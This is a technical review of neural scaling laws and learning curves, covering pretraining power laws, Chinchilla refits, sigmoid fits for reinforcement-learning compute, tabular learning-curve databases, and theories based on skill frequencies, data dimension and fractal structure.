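*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, measured how error falls with training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. According to Viering and Loog, the paper found power laws over several orders of magnitude of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about 7 times as much data at an exponent of 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. The exponent depended mainly on the domain, while the network's design mostly changed the constant c. The power law did not hold with very little data, because the networks did no better than guessing.

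In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2021), Derek Hoiem and colleagues fitted curves with a floor and found larger exponents for error rates, between 0.3 and 0.7. The floor may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also studied different tasks.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Besides the compute exponent of 0.05 that Ord examined, they found power laws with exponents of 0.076 for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.095 for data. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters or 1,500 times as much data. Each law holds only if the other resources are not a bottleneck. More data stops helping, for example, if the network is too small or its training too short.

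Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put model size and data into one formula with a floor, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) models a language model's loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads in training. Fitting this equation to more than 400 training runs gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

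The formula shows how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so a larger model leaves less compute for data. Minimising L for a fixed budget gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

where C is the compute. Along this best path, both reducible terms fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published values, model size should grow as C^0.45 and the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.15).

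Kaplan's group had recommended expanding the model much faster than the data, but Hoffmann's group concluded that both should grow at about the same pace. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to details of the Kaplan group's experiments, which had left out the compute used by the network's last layer, given small models too long a warm-up period, and not tuned the training settings for each model size.

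A missing floor could account for much of the gap between the two compute exponents, 0.05 and 0.15. Kaplan's group used no floor. If we put Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 into the steepness formula, an exponent of 0.15 produces a log-log slope of about 0.07 at a loss of 3 and 0.05 at a loss of 2.5. The groups used different text, so their losses are not strictly comparable.

Hoffmann's fit also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the same formula to data recovered from one of the original charts. They got a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. They also found that the original confidence intervals were far too narrow for a few hundred runs. With the corrected values, the best model size grows as C^0.51, which agrees better than the published values do with the advice to scale model and data equally.

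For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's group trained with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fits predict similar losses of 1.94 and 1.97. But the original fit implies that 0.25 of that loss is reducible, while the corrected fit to the same experiments implies only 0.16, which leaves over a third less room for improvement.

In their review, Viering and Loog were not convinced that the early studies of deep networks had established a power law. Hestness and colleagues had not compared it with any other curve or reported how well it fitted, and Viering and Loog had similar reservations about the work of Kaplan's group. A straight line over many orders of magnitude is better evidence than one over a narrow range, but they still considered the power law only a good candidate.

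### Predictions for larger models

Forecasts of larger training runs are a stronger test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. Companies have an incentive to publish their successful forecasts, but few other tests span four orders of magnitude of compute.

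Task scores are harder to predict than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined existing data on how benchmark performance scales and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that small changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. Loss is an average over a huge number of small predictions, whereas a benchmark score may depend on a few hundred answers, each right or wrong, and cannot go above 100%.

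*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, affects results after reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The loss at the end of pretraining predicted scores after a lot of reinforcement learning more closely than it predicted scores before any. Pretraining loss can therefore help predict abilities that a model does not yet show.

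*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the optimal model size, batch size and learning rate each follow a power law in training compute. It also describes earlier work on game-playing systems, in which Elo ratings rose predictably with compute but the average score per game was too uneven to forecast.

These experiments support a power law with a floor over the ranges tested, and for GPT-4 it held well beyond the runs used to fit it. None of the results shows whether the pretraining curves of the largest 2026 models still follow one power law. Companies publish little about those runs, and outsiders cannot afford to repeat them.

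### Power laws with breaks

If the exponent changes at some scale, a single power law will fail however carefully the floor is fitted. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break it is

L = E + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When x is far above d, the bracket contributes another factor of x^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The parameter f controls how gradual the change is.

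Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula to results from vision, language and other areas, and it extrapolated better than the rival formulas in most of their comparisons. It can also describe errors that rise for a while before falling again, because c₁ can be negative.

One break raises the number of parameters from three to six, and every further break adds three more. A short series has too few points to estimate that many reliably. A broken power law describes a change in slope well once the change has begun, but it can't rule out another one beyond the data. If the slope changes sharply at 10^24 operations, runs that stop at 10^22 contain almost no evidence of it.

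### Choosing the training data

The experiments above mostly added more data of the same kind, but the quality of the examples can also change the curve. Kadie describes a 1989 study by Gaines of a program that learned rules for prescribing contact lenses. The program needed 18 examples when an expert supplied the critical cases and 90 when the examples were merely correct and representative. When 25% of the examples were wrong, it needed 326. With 10% errors and one irrelevant attribute, it needed 1,970.

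Ben Sorscher and colleagues argued in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) that choosing which training examples to keep can change the shape of the learning curve as well as its height. In a large random sample, most new examples repeat what the network has already learned, so each one improves it less than the last. They analysed a simple network that learns to imitate another network. Its error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the examples were ranked perfectly by difficulty and the researcher kept only the hardest, taking a smaller fraction as the pool grew. In the same analysis, keeping the easy examples worked better when data were scarce.

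In image recognition experiments, selecting which examples to train on made error fall faster than a power law over the range tested. But the theory requires an accurate measure of how difficult each example is. Sorscher and colleagues tested ten measures on ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs, and most of those that had worked well on small datasets did poorly.

The result also depends on plotting error against the number of examples kept rather than the number collected. Suppose training on a whole pool of P examples gives an error proportional to 1/P, and a well-chosen subset of about ln P examples does just as well. The error is then exponential in the size of the subset but still a power law in the size of the pool. Here selection saves training compute but doesn't reduce the amount of data that has to be collected.

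Later work found further limits to data selection. Fadhel Ayed and Soufiane Hayou showed in *Data Pruning and Neural Scaling Laws* (2023) that methods that score each example can do worse than random selection when they discard most of the data. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Sachin Goyal and colleagues found that, for models trained on captioned images, a small, strictly filtered dataset was best for short training runs. In longer runs, its examples became less useful as the model saw them repeatedly, and a larger dataset of lower average quality did better. Selecting data can lower the curve, but these results give little reason to forecast an exponential fall in error for large models.

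### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of training compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite an increase of more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. They modelled the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed, as an S-shaped function of compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

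R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. The curve is an ordinary logistic when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Plotted against compute itself, it approaches its ceiling more slowly than a logistic would, because the remaining gap eventually shrinks as a power law, C^(−B). The curve is also a special case of Caballero's formula, with a flat first segment and one break.

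In one comparison, B was about 2 for the preferred method. With B = 2, half the total gain remains to be made at C_mid, a fifth at twice that compute and a seventeenth at four times. This curve is much steeper in its late stage than any pretraining law, but it levels off at a limit that can be far below a perfect score.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems from a set of about 53,000. The researchers kept 1,000 of these problems out of training and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. They compared design choices in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a method called ScaleRL, and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours.

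Khatri and colleagues preferred the sigmoid to a power law for three reasons. A pass rate has an upper bound, and other researchers had found that sigmoids predict such measures better. A power law goes to minus infinity as compute approaches zero, so it fits only after the early data have been discarded, and even their longest fit had only about 75 measurements. The sigmoid was also far more stable. They fitted both curves to the largest run and compared the predicted ceilings:

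| Data used in the fit | Ceiling from power law | Ceiling from sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data, such as that from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid fit allowed only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have made the power law's worst error. But the best-fitting ceiling was well inside that range, so the restriction probably did not determine the result.

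For the held-out test, they fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run and predicted the next 50,000. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the pass rate up to 45,000. In their plots, the later measurements lie close to both predictions. These tests extend compute only two or three times, far less than the ten-thousandfold step to GPT-4. A curve near its ceiling also changes little when compute doubles, so the accurate forecasts are weaker evidence for the sigmoid than the power law's failure.

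Two replies accept the sigmoid but question its use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* notes that the plateau appears only after very long training, so shorter runs cannot identify the ceiling. Its data were sufficient to fit the sigmoid reliably for only one model size, 20 million parameters. It instead uses a straight line against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the sigmoid and the straight line both fit with an average R² above 0.99. Both also predict mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute used in the fit, but their predictions for coding and planning vary more.

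The formula shows why the line works for about one doubling. For a sigmoid with B = 2, the tangent at the midpoint predicts 85% of the total gain at twice the midpoint compute, close to the sigmoid's 80%. At four times the midpoint compute, the sigmoid reaches 94% and the tangent predicts an impossible 119%. The line is adequate for planning the next run, but it cannot be used to predict where the returns will end.

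A fitted ceiling applies to one training method, and a better method or a larger model can exceed it. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, calculating the network's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model passed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that the smaller one used. Three repeats of the same method gave ceilings within about 0.015 of one another, so these changes are much larger than the random variation.

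### Tests on hundreds of datasets

Scaling-law studies usually test one kind of network on a few large datasets. Other researchers have compared learning-curve formulas across many learning methods on smaller problems, mostly classification of tabular data.

Brumen, Černezel and Bošnjak (2021), in *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling*, trained four kinds of classifier on up to 130 public datasets. They fitted a power law, an exponential and a logarithm, each with a constant term, to every curve. The power law fitted best and usually forecast best. But when they fitted only the first quarter of each curve, the squared error of the forecasts did not clearly separate the power law from the exponential. Their forecast score also covered the whole curve, including the part used for fitting, so it was not a pure held-out test.

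An earlier study led by Brumen had reached the opposite conclusion. It used one decision-tree program on 121 datasets, and at least one formula fitted well on 86 of them. Viering and Loog report that the exponential had the lowest error on 64 of these and the power law on 13. The earlier study judged only the fit, while the later one also tested forecasts and covered more methods. The later study also built its curves differently, adding 25 training examples at a time instead of 10 and keeping class proportions constant. Such choices may be enough to change which formula does best.

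Brumen and colleagues contrast their power-law result with the exponential learning curves of individual people. A classifier learning one dataset is a single learner, so averaging over learners cannot explain its power law. But its error rate is an average over easy and hard test examples, and that averaging could also produce a power law.

The largest collections of such curves are the Learning Curve Database and its revision. Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023), in *LCDB 1.0*, trained 20 methods on what they counted as 246 datasets. The training sets started at 16 examples and grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time, and each point is an average over 25 ways of splitting the data. Formulas with four parameters extrapolated better than the usual power laws, exponentials and logarithms with two or three. The best was a formula called MMF4, and a stretched exponential came close behind:

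MMF4: (a·b + c·n^d)/(b + n^d)

stretched exponential: c − b·e^(−a·n^d)

Mohr and colleagues advise caution because they had trouble getting some of the fits to work.

MMF4 can be rearranged as c + (a − c)/(1 + n^d/b), which is the sigmoid that Khatri's group used, with training examples in place of compute. It starts at the level a, which can represent guessing, and ends as a power law that approaches c. A power law with a floor cannot describe a learner that starts at the level of guessing. The same formula did well in two very different settings, probably because both involve bounded scores and include the early stage of learning.

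### Curves that get worse

All of these formulas assume that more data helps. In *LCDB 1.1*, the 2025 revision, Yan, Mohr and Viering tested that assumption with 32 methods, 265 datasets and four times as many training-set sizes. They also found that the first database actually covered only 196 datasets. They called a curve ill-behaved if the error rose significantly at some point, or if the returns to data increased significantly instead of diminishing. About 15% of curves were ill-behaved, almost twice the previous estimate. This count is conservative because it includes only violations too large to be noise.

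The failures included peaking, in which the error falls, rises to a maximum and then falls again. For one classical method, the peak is highest when the number of examples equals the number of measured features. In dipping, the error rises and never recovers. In a phase transition, the error drops suddenly after a long period of slow progress. Standardising the scale of the input features rarely fixed these problems.

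The share of ill-behaved curves varied greatly by method. It was 1.5% for decision trees and for CatBoost, a popular method that combines many trees, 5.3% for logistic regression, and 28% for a standard neural network. Among newer neural networks designed for tables, it was 1.5% for TabPFN v2 (on the 210 datasets small enough for it), 5.3% for RealMLP and 74% for TabNet. TabPFN and RealMLP were designed using some of the same datasets, so the figures for both may be too low.

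These percentages do not carry over to large language models, because they come from far smaller datasets and because researchers choose a language model's size and settings to suit the amount of data. But scaling-law studies also measure far fewer points along each curve, so they could miss a narrow peak. Yan and colleagues confirm that standard formulas fit ill-behaved curves worse. They add that, for choosing between methods, extrapolating a formula is often no better than picking the method with the lowest error at the last measured size.

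### What theory guarantees

Olivier Bousquet and colleagues proved which long-run curves the best possible learner can have, in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2021). The learner has to sort examples into two classes. It knows a collection of possible rules, called a concept class, and one of them labels every example correctly. Depending on the concept class, the error of the best learner falls in one of three ways:

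- exponentially in the number of examples n
- in proportion to 1/n
- arbitrarily slowly, meaning that for any rate of improvement, however slow, some source of examples makes the learner improve more slowly still

No concept class has a best rate between these, such as 1/√n or 1/n².

A simple case shows how error can fall exponentially with the number of training examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier has to distinguish two equally likely groups of points that lie far apart. It misclassifies a new point only if all n training examples came from the other group, so its expected error is 2^(−n), or about 0.1% after ten examples.

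Viering and Loog describe an approximate theory in which the speed of learning depends on the gap between the best rule and the second best. If the gap is clear, the data eliminate every wrong rule at some minimum rate, and the error falls exponentially. If some wrong rules are arbitrarily close to the best one, the error falls more slowly, as a power law. Some experiments fit this theory. Small neural networks had exponential curves on two artificial problems with yes-or-no features and power-law curves on problems with continuous features, though the difference in fit was not always clear.

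Older theory seemed to favour power laws because its upper bounds on error shrink as 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Each bound covers the worst source of examples for that n, and the worst source can change as n grows. A real learning curve follows one source throughout, so it can fall much faster than the bounds. Bousquet's theorem fixes the source before letting n grow, which is closer to what happens in an experiment.

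The theorem shows that learning from examples need not follow a power law, but it does not explain the power laws that people observe. Its only power law has an exponent of 1, whereas language models have exponents well below that. The theorem also assumes error-free labels and the best possible learner, and as far as anyone knows, text prediction meets neither condition. A learner in the slow category can follow a power law with a small exponent, but it can equally follow many other curves.

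The theorem also applies only in the limit of unlimited data. An error that eventually falls exponentially may appear to follow a power law over any range a laboratory can test. Explanations of the observed exponents therefore need assumptions about the data, such as Novikov's assumption that a few situations are common and very many are rare.

### Which curve to try first

For pretraining loss, the first choice is a power law with a floor, fitted to runs whose model size and settings suit each compute budget. If model size and data vary separately, Hoffmann's two-term formula is better. The forecaster should keep the largest runs out of the fit and report a range for the floor, since the floor was uncertain even with a few hundred runs. A broken power law is worth adding only if the residuals bend in a way that a floor cannot explain.

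For task accuracy, the MMF4 sigmoid is the better starting point when the data include scores near chance. If all the scores come from the upper part of the curve, a power law that levels off at a ceiling gives nearly the same curve with one fewer parameter. Both choices assume that the score improves steadily, which is worth checking first because it doesn't on many benchmarks or with some learning methods.

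For reinforcement learning, a straight line fitted against the logarithm of compute is enough to predict the result of one more doubling. A sigmoid is the natural choice for predicting further ahead, but its estimated ceiling is unreliable until the measurements have started to level off. Even then, the ceiling applies only to that model, training data and method.

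## Judging fractal and self-similar explanations

A power law has the same form at every scale, so people who find one in learning data sometimes call language, progress or intelligence itself fractal. The word can refer to three different claims. The first is that tasks contain a few common situations and very many rare ones. The second is that data examples lie on a surface whose dimension determines how fast errors fall. The third is that a large S-curve of growth over time consists of smaller S-curves.

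A straight line on log-log axes is consistent with all of these claims. An explanation helps a forecaster only if it also predicts something more specific, such as the line's slope, where the line will end, or how it will change with different training data.

### Common and rare situations

The simplest model of the claim about tasks comes from Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*. The learner in this model only memorises. It meets situations at random, remembers the right answer for each one, and makes an error only when a situation is new. If situation k has frequency p_k, the chance that it has not come up in n examples is (1 − p_k)^n. The expected error on the next example is therefore

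error(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n

Every term in this sum falls exponentially, but the shape of the total depends on the frequencies. Suppose they follow a power law, p_k = c·k^(−(1+b)), where k = 1 is the most common situation and b is positive. After n examples, the learner has almost certainly met the situations for which n·p_k is well above 1, and has probably missed those for which it is well below 1. The boundary lies where n·p_k = 1, at situation number

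K = (c·n)^(1/(1+b))

The error is roughly the combined frequency of all situations beyond K. Approximating that sum by an integral gives (c/b)·K^(−b), so

error(n) ∝ n^(−b/(1+b))

If b = 1, the exponent is ½, and four times as much data halves the error. The error is about 6.9% after 100 examples, 3.5% after 400 and 1.7% after 1,600. If b = 0.1, rare situations make up much more of the total, the exponent is 1/11, and halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data.

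The error no longer follows a power law if all situations are equally common. With m situations, the error after n examples is (1 − 1/m)^n, or approximately e^(−n/m). For 100 situations, the error is 37% after 100 examples and 0.004% after 1,000.

However, a learning curve can follow a power law when the frequencies do not. Hutter shows that the error falls roughly as 1/n even if the frequencies decline exponentially with k. A power-law curve alone is therefore weak evidence that the tasks have a heavy tail of rare situations. An exponent well below 1 is better evidence. Hutter notes that models with a fixed, finite number of parameters normally have exponents of ½ or 1, and conjectures that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity.

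Hutter also tried the model on about 20,000 words of a book, with a learner that had to memorise a label for each word. A power law fitted the error reasonably well at first, but later the error fell faster than the power law, as it should when the number of different words is finite.

Word frequencies cannot explain the scaling laws of language models, though. The frequency of a word is roughly proportional to 1/k, so b is close to zero and the model predicts almost no improvement with more data. Researchers have fitted data exponents between 0.095 and 0.37 to language models, which would require b to be between about 0.1 and 0.6. If the model applies, language models must be learning units whose frequencies fall faster with rank than word frequencies do.

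Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning and does not know whether the formula holds outside the model. The model's learner never generalises, so seeing the answer to 2 + 3 does not help it answer 3 + 2.

### Skills that arrive one at a time

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced memorised situations with skills, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. These frequencies follow the same power law as in Hutter's model. A network that has learned the first m skills has a reducible loss proportional to m^(−b).

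If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, m is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss falls as a power of network size with exponent b. If each skill requires a fixed number of examples, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with Hutter's exponent b/(1+b). Individual abilities appear abruptly, but the total loss falls smoothly because it averages over many small jumps.

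To test this, Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks. Each input named a subtask and contained 100 random bits, and the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They set b to 0.4. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped at a certain network size or amount of data. The average loss roughly followed the predicted power laws, with exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. This shows that the mechanism works when the skill frequencies follow a power law, but they had built that power law into the data.

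Language is a harder test for the theory. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million word fragments. On some fragments the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but more typically it fell at several sizes. They suggest that such fragments depend on many skills. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

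They also tried to count how often a model uses each skill. They took 10,000 fragments that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose predictions would improve with similar adjustments to the network. Pythia's loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, so if each group represents a skill, group size should fall with rank with a slope of −1.083. Between ranks 100 and 1,000 they measured a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

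That agreement is weak evidence, because the exponent for model size is only the slope's magnitude minus 1. A slope of −1.24 gives an exponent of 0.24, so halving the loss would take 18 times as many parameters, compared with over 4,000 times as many for an exponent of 0.083. An uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope allows any exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes all the estimates for language models from Kaplan's, Hoffmann's and Besiroglu's groups.

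A sharper prediction is that if the exponent for parameters is b, the exponent for data must be b/(1+b), which is always smaller. The table compares this prediction with the published fits.

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Predicted exponent for data | Measured exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
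| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The measured exponent is higher than predicted in all three cases. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, had noted that exponents for data are slightly larger than those for parameters in almost all the studies they knew. Michaud and colleagues concede that larger networks also learn more from the same data, whereas in their model extra parameters only provide room for more skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a formula in which model size and data jointly determine how many skills a model can learn, but in the basic version of the theory the exponent for data is still smaller than the one for parameters.

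### Later work on skills

Other researchers have examined the theory's assumptions separately. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) studied games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of board positions followed a power law in their rank, as the theory requires. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law instead of assuming it, using a percolation model in which random links join data points into clusters of widely varying sizes. Each cluster acts as a subtask. The model gives the same exponents, b and b/(1+b).

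*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports experiments on networks of five widths, with task frequencies that followed power laws with exponents from 0.5 to 2. Wider networks learned rarer tasks, and the boundary between learned and unlearned tasks was close to the theory's prediction. When the frequencies fell steeply, the networks used some of their extra width to learn the most common tasks in more detail instead of starting on rarer ones. This conflicts with the idea that a network either has a skill or lacks it. The experiments did not test whether the exponent of the loss changes as predicted.

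The assumption that skills are independent has attracted the most criticism. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory usually adds up the contributions of separate skills and neglects how some build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but considers models with other learning times, including one in which skills are learned in sequence, like falling dominoes. If a network needs 1/p_k steps to learn skill k, the loss falls as a power law in training steps, with exponent b/(1+b). If it instead learns the skills one after another and each takes equally long, the exponent is b. For the same skill frequencies, with b = 0.4, the exponents are 0.29 and 0.4 respectively.

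Even a sharp jump on a task does not prove that a network has acquired one new skill. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that several partial or joint acquisitions could produce the same jump. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test which computations the network uses inside.

### Three mechanisms behind one curve

Novikov derives the formula b/(1+b) by an argument like Hutter's, and reports that studies of debugging, assembly and repair work had also arrived at it. Novikov's main thesis is that the shape of a learning curve chiefly reflects the environment, with equally common situations producing an exponential and a heavy tail of rare ones producing a power law. The model has some of the same limits as Hutter's, since it assumes that a learner either masters a situation or does not, and that nothing transfers from one situation to another.

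But Novikov also describes three mechanisms that produce power-law curves of the same shape:

- Learners differ in speed, and someone averages their exponential curves.
- One learner faces situations with very different frequencies.
- One learner's error consists of many components, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate.

The last of these can occur when a network learns through many small corrections. If the components' rates follow a power law with exponent −(1+b), and each component's share of the initial error is proportional to its rate, then the error falls as t^(−b/(1+b)) after t steps, just as in the model of rare situations.

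Novikov concludes that we cannot infer a learner's internal structure from an observed learning curve. By the same reasoning, we cannot infer from the curve alone that the environment produced it. To test that, we have to independently measure how often the situations occur, or change their frequencies and see whether the curve changes.

### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan's theory starts from the ability of networks to answer correctly on inputs they have never seen if they have seen similar ones. A photograph contains thousands of pixels, but photographs of one face may differ mainly in angle, lighting and expression, so a few numbers could identify each one. In the theory, a network places its inputs on a surface where a few numbers identify each point, called the data manifold, and uses its parameters to divide that surface into small regions.

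Let d be the dimension of the surface. Dividing a d-dimensional cube into cells of side s takes s^(−d) cells, so with N parameters the side of a cell is proportional to N^(−1/d). Within each cell, the network approximates the true function by a flat slope, and the mismatch is proportional to s². The usual losses grow as the square of the mismatch, so

loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is 4 times as many for d = 8 and 32 times as many for d = 20.

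An ordinary smooth cube gives the same power law, so this argument does not require the data to be fractal. Fractals are relevant because a fractal dimension also describes how quickly the number of pieces needed to cover a shape grows as the pieces shrink.

Researchers can test the theory because they can measure d without looking at the learning curve. Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's final layer. For points spread along a line, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest half the time. This happens a quarter of the time on a plane and about one time in a thousand in ten dimensions.

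They first trained networks to imitate other networks that used between 2 and 19 input features. The measured dimension closely matched 4/α, where α is the exponent of the loss. They then added the outputs of one network with three inputs and another with six. The combined data had more dimensions than either part, but the theory predicts that a network can learn the parts separately, so that only the part with more dimensions determines the exponent. The experiment confirmed this. Few explanations of scaling laws have passed such a specific test. The relation also held well for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, though the power laws were less clear on three other image datasets.

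For language, the prediction was much less precise. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's group had measured corresponds to 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. The theory allows this mismatch because a network can exploit any simple structure in the data, so strictly α need only be at least about 4/d. But with 90 dimensions, the theory would have allowed any exponent above 0.044. The measured dimension is also doubtful, because the method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions and gave a dimension of about 7 within a single passage of text.

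Some later papers calculate the dimension from the exponent, so they can't test whether the two agree. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) applies the formula d = 2/α to the exponent that Hoffmann's group found for language and gets about 5.7. The estimates of 5.7 and 53 for the same kind of data come from different formulas and different fits. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) also relates the dimension to 1/α, but with a numerical factor that can depend on the details of the surface. Unless a theory fixes that factor in advance, researchers can choose it to make almost any measured dimension agree with the exponent.

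Some exponents contain no information about the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, separates two regimes. In the resolution-limited regime, the network or the dataset is too small to capture the details of the surface, and the exponent depends on the data. In the variance-limited regime, for example when an already very wide network becomes wider, the exponent is 1 regardless of the data or the network's design. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) found both kinds of exponent in models trained on molecules. The exponent for model size was about 1, so it contains no information about chemistry. The exponent for data was about 0.54, from which the paper inferred a low dimension.

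*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 review, identifies at least three explanations of resolution-limited scaling and describes the factors behind scaling laws as poorly understood.

### Self-similarity in language

In *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024) measured self-similarity in text directly. They used Google's PaLM 2 to calculate how surprising each word fragment was, given the text before it. They then subtracted the average and kept a running total, which rises through surprising passages and falls through predictable ones.

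If text is self-similar, this graph should look statistically the same over a sentence and over several pages, once both axes are rescaled. Over τ times as much text, its vertical fluctuations should be τ^S times as large. The measured value of S is 0.59 ± 0.08, which corresponds to a fractal dimension of 2 − S, or 1.41. Mandelbrot estimated the dimension of Britain's coastline at 1.25, which means that halving the length of the ruler makes the measured coast about 19% longer, because the shorter ruler follows smaller bays.

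Self-similarity alone does not make text learnable. A random walk with independent steps is self-similar, with S = 0.5, but no amount of training helps to predict its next step. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore also estimated the Hurst parameter H, which measures the tendency of surprising stretches of text to follow other surprising stretches. H is 0.5 for independent steps and higher when dependence extends over long distances. They found H = 0.70 ± 0.09 for text overall, 0.79 for computer code and 0.50 for a collection of unrelated mathematics questions. A valid measure should give 0.5 for the mathematics questions, since one question does not help to predict the next.

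None of these numbers measures how quickly a model learns. The study did not test whether models learn faster from text with a higher S or H, so it gives no reason to expect a particular exponent in a scaling law.

It did test whether H helps to predict benchmark scores. Across 12 language models, adding H to a standard measure of prediction error raised the share of variance explained from about 65% to over 86%. But each model's H was calculated from that model's own predictions, so differences in H reflect the models more than the language. H was 0.64 for all four models in the oldest family, T5, and between 0.66 and 0.69 for the eight PaLM and PaLM 2 models. H may therefore partly indicate which family a model belongs to, and 12 models are too few to rule this out.

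If the fractal structure of language matters for learning, models might benefit from training on longer passages. In a second test, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained three billion-parameter models, one each on passages of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The models trained on longer passages did no better on the benchmarks. This is one experiment at one model size, but it is the only one in the study that tested a consequence of self-similarity for training.

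### S-curves made of S-curves

In *Fractal Aspects of Natural Growth* (1994), Modis proposed that a large S-curve of growth over calendar time can be broken down into a succession of smaller ones. Perrin Meyer's *Bi-Logistic Growth*, from the same year, fits the sum of two logistics to systems that grow in two phases. Later software extended the method to more than two logistics.

Such a sum can trace an exponential. Suppose, for example, that a technology starts at level 1, and five S-curves then add 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Their midpoints are one period apart, at times 0 to 4, and each curve takes one period to rise from 10% to 90% of its height.

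| Time | Sum of S-curves | Exponential, doubling every period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 31.8 | 48.8 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 97.6 |

Up to time 4, the sum stays within about 4% of the exponential, although every component saturates. Growth ends because there is no sixth curve, and the data up to time 4 show almost no sign of this.

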